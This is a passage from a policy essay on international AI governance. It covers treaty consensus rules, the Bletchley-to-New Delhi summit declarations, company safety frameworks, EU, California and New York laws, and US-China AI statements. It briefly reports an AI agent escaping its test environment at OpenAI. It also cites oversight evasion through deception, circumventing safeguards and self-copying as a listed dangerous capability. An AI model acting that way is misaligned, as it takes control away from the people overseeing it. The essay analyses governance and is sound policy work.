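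It is unclear how much of this the 2019 principles caused. Russia and the United States were already resisting a treaty when they accepted the principles, and they accepted them because the principles required so little. In that respect the principles reflected an existing refusal to agree to a treaty, much as the Forest Principles had. The talks that followed may have done more harm than the text, because each new mandate gave supporters of a treaty a reason to stay in Geneva for another two or three years instead of negotiating elsewhere without the objectors. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the latest mandate a "significant step forward", and it does move the experts from collecting elements to drafting a text. If they recommend a protocol in 2028, the principles will look like a slow step towards a treaty. Løvold expects more delay and thinks that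 serious governments should leave the talks.

### The consensus rule

In the weapons convention, the chair adopts a decision without a vote if no government formally objects. A government can let through a text it dislikes, but any one of the 128 can block it, so supporters tend to weaken a proposal in advance until they think even the most reluctant member won't object. The experts must adopt their 2028 report, including its recommendation on legal form, in the same way, so one government could keep the word "protocol" out of it.

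Governments can decline to join a protocol, but they still have reasons to block it, because a protocol adopted in Geneva would put pressure on states that stayed out. Their allies might refuse to take part in operations with prohibited weapons, and campaigners could cite the protocol as a legal standard when criticizing them. Russia and the United States also want a say in the wording in case the rules eventually come to be regarded as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty.

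The consensus rule lets a single government veto an agreement by refusing it. The rule is often blamed for the failure, and it certainly shaped what happened that night, but it has an effect only when a government refuses. The United Nations committee that worked on the Outer Space Treaty also operated by consensus, and the IAEA's members adopted the notification convention without a vote. In both cases, no government wanted to use the rule to block agreement.

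Supporters of a treaty can get around a consensus rule by taking the treaty to another forum. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty on the arms trade at a United Nations conference that required consensus. Five days later, its sponsors took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. In 1996, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could agree only on new restrictions on landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban outside the convention. In December 1997, 122 governments signed the ban in Ottawa, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

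The landmine treaty was still worth a good deal, because the many countries that joined cleared minefields and destroyed stockpiles. A similar treaty would be worth much less for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because only a few countries have companies that build them. A treaty to halt large training runs would restrict almost nobody if it left out the United States and China. Its supporters therefore cannot easily escape a veto by changing the venue.

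Requiring consensus could also cause trouble after a triggered agreement is in force. If members had to agree unanimously that the threshold had been crossed, the country whose company crossed it could block the finding. The invented clause in which six of nine scientists decide avoids this, but governments would have to accept that voting rule at the start, before they know whose company will cross the threshold first.

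### What separates the treaties from the failures

The clearest difference is what the most important governments wanted. The Soviet Union and the United States both favoured a space treaty by 1966, and the Soviet Union supported accident reporting within three weeks of Chernobyl. On forests, space conduct and autonomous weapons, at least one government that the others could hardly do without still objected at the end. Supporters had large majorities on autonomous weapons, but these did not help them much.

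The treaties also required less of governments. A government gives up little by promising to keep bombs out of orbit or to tell its neighbours about a radioactive cloud if it has no plans to do otherwise. A forest convention might have reduced export earnings, and limits on autonomous weapons might deprive an army of an advantage it is already paying for. As with the US-Soviet agreements, this is more encouraging for a duty to report AI incidents than for a duty to halt training runs.

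The successful negotiations seem to have gone faster because usable wording was ready. Diplomats could copy the 1963 principles and the 1985 guidelines into treaties with few changes, but the Forest Principles offered them little to copy. Governments promised to reconsider the matter later for both space and forests, so that promise does not explain the different outcomes. Shocks don't explain them either, since the space treaty came without a disaster, and no treaty followed China's anti-satellite test even though it created a great deal of debris.

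Five cases cannot show which of these differences explains the outcomes. In both successes the duty was easy to meet, the main powers agreed and a draft was ready, so the effects of the three cannot be separated. Easy duties are probably also one reason the main powers agreed. The cases are well known partly because of how they ended, and a different five might suggest a different explanation. The Ottawa treaty already fits the pattern poorly, because it required armies to give up a weapon they used and it went ahead without the largest powers. The experts on autonomous weapons meet again in March 2027, and their talks could still lead to a treaty.

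## Agreed thresholds: the AI summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

When the main powers decided they wanted treaties on outer space and nuclear accidents, diplomats already had usable wording. For frontier AI, the natural place to look for such wording is the series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At Seoul, ministers from 27 countries planned to work out thresholds for severe AI risk in time for the Paris summit, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi declaration mentions thresholds.

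### Bletchley: agreement about the danger

The UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 28 countries, including the United States and China, and New Zealand joined a year later. These countries and the European Union warned that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people fail to keep a system doing what they intended. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

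The governments were much less specific about what they would do. They said they would identify shared risks, study them together and develop national policies, which might differ. The closest they came to setting a consequence was a promise to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each government to decide when action is appropriate. They also encouraged the companies building frontier models to be open about how they measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

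Two projects came out of the summit and the preparations for it, although the declaration itself did not commission any specific work. A ministerial statement to the UK Parliament describes a "State of the Science" report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and a new AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test models and research their risks.

### Seoul: a plan to define thresholds

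The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced three texts, all published in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on safety research. On the second, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed a longer Ministerial Statement. China signed none of the three, although its representatives attended the ministers' meeting (MLex, 2024). The list of countries on the Ministerial Statement also omits Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

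Only the ministers took up thresholds. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be "severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also planned to define the capabilities that could pose such risks, with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, presented this as the main result of the meeting.

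The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" means that governments would judge a model as if it had no safeguards. If a model can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it crosses the threshold even if its developer adds a filter that blocks such requests. This is a sensible way to design a trigger, because a developer cannot avoid it just by pointing to its safeguards. But someone still has to decide whether the filter is good enough, and the ministers did not choose anyone to do so.

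They did name two kinds of dangerous capability. One was the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors, such as terrorists, in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other was the ability or tendency to evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people, getting around safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission.

Making either measurable would have taken much more work. An evaluator could give a hundred amateurs laboratory planning tasks, let half of them use the model and compare the results. If 30 per cent of those with the model succeeded, compared with 20 per cent of those without it, governments would still have to decide whether that difference counted as meaningful assistance.

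The ministers' list does not include AI research automation. A company's models might do nearly all its research, with staff approving each step, without having either of the listed capabilities. The ministers also limited their promise of national rules for managing risk to models that are "commercially or publicly available", and a developer can automate its research with models it never releases. The sentences about thresholds do not have this limit, so the proposals could have covered unreleased models if governments had written those proposals.

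Even if the ministers had done everything they planned, they would only have produced proposals for governments to consider. They mentioned "proactive measures" against dangerous capabilities but did not describe any.

### Paris: the deadline passes

France hosted the next summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the declaration, according to the list the Prime Minister of Canada published with the text. China signed this time, but the United States and Britain did not.

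The threshold proposals were due by then, but the declaration contains neither the proposals nor a new deadline. It has one paragraph on "Trust and Safety", in which the signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted "the voluntary commitments launched there". They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", but made no such promise about its role in weapons or the possible loss of human control. Most of the text is about access to AI, jobs, energy use and development.

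Outside the summits, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, asked for public comments on AI risk thresholds in 2024. But the 27 governments did not turn such work into a common position at Paris.

There are several plausible reasons. The ministers had not assigned the task to any organisation, and the French hosts were more interested in other subjects. AI companies had promised at Seoul to set their own thresholds, which may have made government thresholds seem less urgent. A new US president had also taken office three weeks before the summit and had no attachment to the previous administration's plans.

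Britain and the United States explained their refusals differently. A British government spokesperson complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not properly address harder questions of national security. The American government explained less, but Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry and that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. Some critics suspected that Britain was following Washington, which British officials denied.

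A year later, both countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which is even less specific about governance and security. That makes the British explanation harder to accept, though Britain may have seen no reason to reject a text that committed it to so little.

### New Delhi: everyone signs

The Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Other published totals differ slightly, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91.

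The New Delhi declaration does not use the words "safety", "risk", "frontier" or "governance", but it uses "voluntary" ten times. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley. In that section, the governments recognised the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". They added that understanding "the potential security aspects remains important", without naming any danger. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a new, voluntary and non-binding platform for sharing technical tools, tests and good practice.

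Set against the five parts of a triggered agreement, the Seoul Ministerial Statement is the high point of the series.

| Text | Measured quantity | Threshold | Arbiter | Consequence | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | None, but a call for "appropriate evaluation metrics" | None | None | To "as appropriate act" | None |
| Seoul, leaders, 2024 | None, but an intention to make testing methods more compatible | None | None | None | None |
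| Seoul, ministers, 2024 | Two kinds of dangerous capability, without a way to measure them | Planned, with proposals due before Paris | None | Unspecified "proactive measures" | None |
| Paris, 2025 | None | None | None | None | None |
| New Delhi, 2026 | None, but a platform for sharing tests | None | None | None | None |

None of these texts has the final clauses of a treaty, and they use the verbs of political statements: governments "resolve", "plan", "recognize" and "take note". The United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, neither of which includes a plan to set thresholds. The United States also endorsed the one text that does include such a plan, but China did not.

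### Did safety give way to promotion?

A common criticism is that the summit series began with safety and turned into an advertisement for AI. Critics can find plenty of evidence for this in the New Delhi summit. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) describes five days of heads of state and technology executives, and the Fortune headline puts "a $200 billion boost" next to the declaration. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes the change more kindly, saying that the first three summits placed significant emphasis on frontier risks and safety and that India widened the discussion to economic and social development.

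The declarations' safety content fell most sharply between Seoul and Paris, a year before New Delhi. At Bletchley, governments had already opened with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and recommended a "pro-innovation" approach. At Seoul, they made innovation and inclusivity official goals alongside safety, in the same statement that contains the plan for thresholds. Commitments on severe risks still became more specific in the six months between those two summits, before nearly disappearing at Paris.

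The comparison also mixes different groups of governments. Ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration, while 87 countries endorsed the one from New Delhi. Many of the newcomers have no frontier AI company and were more concerned about whether their citizens could use AI at all. A text that has to suit Russia, the United States and Bhutan is likely to be vague whatever the host wants. But this cannot explain what happened to the Seoul plan, because its 27 supporters could have published their proposals without anyone else's signature.

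The change of government in the United States probably explains more. The United States supported thresholds in 2024 and refused to sign even the mild Paris text nine months later.

There is little sign that the United States or China would have accepted binding limits on frontier AI in 2023, so the declarations probably did not take the place of a treaty. They may have displaced some preparation for one, since ministers got credit in 2024 for work on thresholds that was left out of the next declaration.

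### What lasted: the institutes and their network

The report led by Bengio continued despite the change of subject and became the International AI Safety Report. The leaders' annex at Seoul also led to an international network for AI safety research. In the annex, leaders expressed a "shared ambition" to develop the network and welcomed the creation of national AI safety institutes. The network began work six months later, in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China.

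The same summit produced plans for a network and for thresholds in equally cautious language, but only the network plan led to anything lasting. The network needed little more than cooperation between officials who already wanted to work together. Thresholds would have forced governments to say which models were too dangerous without safeguards, and eventually what they would do about them. This outcome is consistent with the argument by Downs and colleagues that governments tend to keep promises that require little of them.

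Several of the institutes have since changed names and priorities. Britain's is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, and FedScoop reported that its main job, evaluating models, stayed more or less the same. But ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* lists another task, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". With that task, the center is not well placed to help write an international threshold for American companies.

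The US AI safety center has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, reports that the center has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become involved and that staff now had to report to it informally. Critics fear political interference with the center's findings, while others hope closer ties to the White House will bring it more money and influence.

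Congress could make the center harder for a president to close or redirect by establishing it in law, though this would not guarantee its independence. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill that would establish it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

The network also dropped "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, as the UK government announced in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept "safety" in their names.

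The renamed network has produced guidance that a triggered agreement could use. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance document, completed around the time of a July meeting in Seoul. The document covers how to choose tests, make results comparable between evaluators and get a model to perform at its best, and what records to keep.

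These details matter because the same model can score very differently under different conditions. Suppose governments set a threshold at 50 per cent on some test of dangerous knowledge. One institute gives a model a single attempt at each question and reports 42 per cent. Another gives it ten attempts, counts the best, and reports 61 per cent. Unless the agreement specifies the method, the two institutes' governments can disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold.

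Under the earlier calculation of credit and cost, shared methods of this kind make a later treaty easier to reach, but so far only slightly. The guidance gives recommendations to outside evaluators, and no government has agreed to act on their results. The network plans to work next on agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. That work would be more useful for measuring research automation.

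### What Helsinki had

At Helsinki in 1975, governments set a troop threshold that later negotiators could lower, and they agreed to meet again to review their commitments. The AI summits have set no numerical threshold and have no standing mandate to review and tighten earlier promises.

At Bletchley, governments looked forward to "meeting again in 2024", and at Seoul they looked forward to the summit in France, but they did not ask the next host to report on progress since the previous summit. Each host has largely chosen its own themes and which countries to invite. France could therefore let the threshold work lapse without any government having to propose abandoning it. If the Seoul ministers had agreed to open the Paris summit with a report on thresholds, their successors would at least have had to explain why no progress had been made.

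The Helsinki governments took eleven years to agree on stricter rules. The AI summit series is only three years old, so on that timetable it is too early to call it a failure, but eleven years is a very long time in AI. The governments at the AI summits also had the advantage of technical institutes from the beginning.

The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Geneva summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), from the Swiss communications office BAKOM, gives the summit's two priorities as prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI. Safety is therefore back on the programme, at least for the use of AI. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit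 2027* (2026) adds that the government wants joint approaches that last beyond the summit, and names Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the European physics laboratory CERN, as its delegate.

The plans published in August 2026 do not mention thresholds or a review of earlier declarations. They leave room for new subjects, though, and the Swiss are inviting governments, companies and researchers to consultations before the summit. The governments that planned thresholds at Seoul could use those meetings to present the proposals they had meant to finish for Paris. They would need to bring in China, which was never part of their plan, but they would not need all the New Delhi signatories to agree.

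## Conditional promises by companies: from Seoul to national law

The day before the ministers at Seoul announced their plan for thresholds, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds of their own by the same deadline, the Paris summit. The governments' proposals never appeared, but most of the companies eventually published something. Lawmakers in the European Union, California and New York have since made parts of the companies' promise compulsory.

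### What the companies promised

In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each signatory promised to publish a safety framework describing how it measures and limits severe risks from its models. The framework would set thresholds above which a risk is "intolerable". Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta from the United States and Zhipu AI from China.

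This promise is written as a trigger, and its consequence is more severe than any that governments accepted at the summits. The companies agreed to take advice from outsiders, including their home governments "as appropriate", but each company still chooses the threshold, tests its own model, decides whether the result is bad enough, and can rewrite the framework later.

The promise had no legal force either, and the British government showed no urgency about giving it any. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reports that the technology department, asked when it would push for mandatory commitments, replied that the agreements "speak for themselves". The article also cites a Politico report that four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let Britain's institute test their models before release, but three had not yet done so.

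Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20. Twelve of the 20 had published frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published none, including Mistral and all three Chinese companies. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

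At least six of the twelve frameworks cover AI research automation: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Magic, a small coding company. They set different thresholds for dangerous automation. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, one test for the highest level is whether AI speeds up progress to about five times the 2024 pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace. If research sped up threefold at both companies, it would cross Anthropic's threshold but might not cross OpenAI's.

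### What lawmakers made compulsory

Company frameworks were a foundation for all three laws, as the research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The laws differ in how much of the Seoul promise they retain.

| | EU AI Act and code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Publish a framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours |
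| Left to the company | Whether to sign the code; where to set its risk limits | Where to set thresholds; whether to hold back a model | Where to set thresholds; whether to hold back a model |
| Enforced by | European Commission | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office |
| Largest fine | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
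| Status | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU kept the most of what companies promised in Seoul. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the developer of such a model must assess and reduce that risk. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to do this. Companies that sign it promise to define how much risk they will accept and to go ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level. The code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider.

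Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did, must show in some other way that it obeys the Act. The Commission can evaluate a model itself and demand that the company restrict or withdraw it, so the developer is no longer the only judge. For a company with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the largest fine would be $600 million.

However, the Act has a gap that matters for research automation. Its duties apply mainly to models that companies put on the European market, so they largely do not cover a model that a developer uses only inside its own California laboratories to do research.

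California's law does apply to such models. Large developers must cover the risks of internal use in their frameworks and send the state a summary of their assessments of those risks every three months. But a company that crosses its own threshold has to stop only if it committed to doing so in its framework.

Legislators in both states first sought stricter laws. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill, SB 1047, that would have banned the release of a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York's legislature passed a similar ban in 2025, then dropped it in amendments agreed with the governor to bring the law closer to California's. Supporters gave up the ban to get legal force, the same trade-off Raustiala described for treaties.

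The state laws also show how quickly a measured threshold can go out of date. Both apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026). Some of the strongest models may therefore fall outside the laws' definition. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and would probably still cover them.

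The federal government has tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a moratorium on them, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and asked for a federal law to replace them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still treated SB 53 as a law to comply with. But the dispute makes state laws an unreliable basis for international agreements.

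### One company reaches its threshold

Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, with a simple trigger. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company promised to stop training a model that reached a given threshold unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. An executive said it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". SB 53, already in force, did not prevent the change.

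Two weeks earlier, the company had decided that its newest model did not cross the research threshold then in use, but added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult", according to its policy history (Anthropic, 2026). The company may have removed the consequence because it expected to reach the threshold soon. Competition, the reason Anthropic gave, would also explain the removal. GovAI thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments nobody would follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

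Under the current policy, a model meets the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the pace of progress also meets it if the doubling is plausibly due in large part to automation and seems likely to lead to still faster progress. Suppose computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year. Together, these gains equal a ninefold increase in computing power, or 81-fold over two years. The pace has doubled if the company achieves the 81-fold gain in one year. Doubling the researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the work does not always bring twice the progress.

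On 10 November 2026 Anthropic said in an amendment to the prospectus for its share offering that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the finding on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company will "observe or expect".

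That wording is worth copying because evidence of faster research arrives only after the research has produced a better model, so a trigger that waits for proof will go off after the change it was meant to catch. However, the wording requires outsiders to judge a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) had already called it plausible that the company crossed the threshold by July, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

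The policy's demands at this threshold are mild, and none requires the company to stop or slow down. It calls for ambitious research on security, systematic tests for dangerous tendencies in Claude, and detailed logs of all critical AI development. AI systems are to search these logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists one of the planned measures, an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards, as completed on 6 October, before the announcement.

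Anthropic must also get an outside review when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a model that crosses the threshold. But the company said at about the same time that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to cross it. Because the finding was about future models, it is unclear whether the review duty has begun. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

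An appendix to the policy still contains a duty to delay. It applies if Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The condition about competitors would be hard to meet with OpenAI and Google so close.

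The episode still counts against the fear that whoever is closest to a trigger's threshold will deny having reached it. Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold, though no regulator forced it to. But it had little to lose, since the consequence was light. A company selling shares can also be sued for leaving out important facts, so Anthropic may have told investors sooner than it would have told the public.

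### Limits agreed between laboratories

If a company abandons a pause because its competitors have not made the same promise, the obvious remedy is for all of them to make it together. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed this on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", as quoted by Downes (2026). A laboratory would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each limit.

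They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, which their chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Laboratories already track perplexity during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

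Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the proposal leaves out where the first limit lies, who would check, and what would happen to a laboratory that ignored it. So the proposal has a measured quantity and the outline of a consequence, but no threshold, arbiter or legal force. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh for a first proposal, and OpenAI says that in September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped from its test environment, and that the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

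Kaplan replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw problems with basing limits on perplexity. He thought that it misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that capping it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems.

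Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives a rough estimate of a cap's effect, based on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability grew about half as fast over time as it did at the open-weight frontier (the plausible range was 35 to 75 per cent). If the most advanced private models behave similarly, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Laboratories that could no longer improve their pretraining would also put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

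A triggered agreement on research automation should probably measure automation directly, even though perplexity is easier to compute. In September 2026 Anthropic proposed measuring the extent to which AI carries out AI research, and published its own figures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

### A route to an international duty, or a way of doing without one?

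National laws make a later agreement easier, much as the earlier calculation requires. Companies have to write down thresholds, officials learn to read them, and governments receive incident reports they could exchange. Companies under strict rules at home may also want foreign rivals to face the same rules. The United States banned most aerosol sprays containing ozone-depleting chemicals in 1978, and American producers later supported international controls, partly because they did not want to be the only ones restricted.

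But these laws create no duty between governments. A legislature can repeal one without breaking a promise to another government, and a California statute gives China no reason to hold back. The laws may also reduce demand for a treaty. The EU needs a treaty less than most because it can regulate any foreign company that wants to sell there, though it has much less control over what that company does in its own laboratories.

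The balance between these effects probably depends on the duty. A state can require incident reports on its own without putting its companies at much of a competitive disadvantage, so national law could largely handle reporting without a treaty. But Anthropic gave up its promise to pause because its rivals had made no such promise, and a government that ordered its own companies to halt would soon hear the same complaint from them. Anthropic's current policy partly addresses this problem with commitments that become stricter when the company can be confident that other developers are taking similar precautions. None of the three laws has a comparable clause, under which a duty to halt would begin once other countries had adopted the same duty.

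## Human control and incident warnings: US and Chinese statements, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China would mostly be waiting for each other if national duties to halt AI training began only once other countries had adopted the same duty. They have no such agreement. Their shared commitments on dangerous AI are a few sentences long, and the first, from November 2024, is about nuclear weapons.

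### Lima: one sentence about nuclear weapons

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. According to the White House statement, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also called for care in developing military AI. China's account described the nuclear commitment in almost the same words, so diplomats had probably agreed on the wording beforehand. The commitment was political, and neither president signed anything.

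The United States, Britain and France had already promised more in 2022, when they told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to make a similar promise. That September about sixty governments endorsed similar wording at a conference on military AI in Seoul, but China did not.

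The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Much of the danger arises earlier, when people and machines work out whether an attack is under way. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a missile alert was false, worked at that stage. A government could replace his successors with an AI model that passes its conclusions straight to the president and still keep the Lima promise, as long as the president gave the order. A president with perhaps ten minutes to decide and a screen showing a 97 per cent probability of attack might have little real control over the decision.

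Biden and Xi did not define human control. They said nothing about AI in targeting or communications, or about conventional weapons that might strike nuclear forces. They also provided no way to check compliance, which would be very hard because each country would have to let a rival examine the software of its nuclear command system.

The promise was easy to make because no president wants to hand this decision to a machine. The United States had already adopted it as national policy, and the Chinese leadership keeps nuclear weapons under tight central control. The promise was shallow by Downs and colleagues' measure. But China had suspended arms control talks with the United States that July over arms sales to Taiwan, so agreeing on any sentence about nuclear weapons was a modest achievement.

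In December 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its wording was broader than the Lima statement's, and the United States voted against it. The vote doesn't prove that Washington had abandoned the Lima position, because governments often oppose such resolutions over particular phrases or over who should discuss the subject.

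### The first dialogue lapses

US and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The National Security Council and the State Department led the US side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, while the United States wanted a specialised channel for managing risk.

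A Chinese press release from August 2024 indicated that there would be a second round of intergovernmental dialogue, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*, but the round did not take place under Biden. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says the channel did not continue after the change of US administration. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two leading AI powers then went more than two years without official talks.

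A political commitment that depends on particular officials can lapse when they leave office. The new administration stopped the Geneva talks, and nothing obliged it to continue them or explain why. The Helsinki governments, by contrast, had written their next meeting into their text.

### Washington: a dialogue and a channel

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments would hold talks on AI, as the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would be about keeping powerful models away from non-state actors and could start within four to eight weeks. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political talks and was still deciding which officials to send.

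The talks took four months to arrange and were held as part of a trade negotiation. Bessent and the US trade representative met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence, after the trade matters. China's commerce ministry still called the meeting the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

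Xi made a state visit to Washington later that week. The two governments then announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents in separate texts, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes together. The texts match almost phrase for phrase, with two differences. The American text uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The next exchange is promised "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

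The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, but Chinese officials kept using the old one. Although the difference hardly matters while both sides mean the same technology, a government could try to avoid a duty under a triggered agreement by arguing that its model was advanced AI but not yet super intelligence.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned that the dialogue must not drift towards global governance.

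The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts valued the working groups it set up because they could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen: two accounts of one meeting

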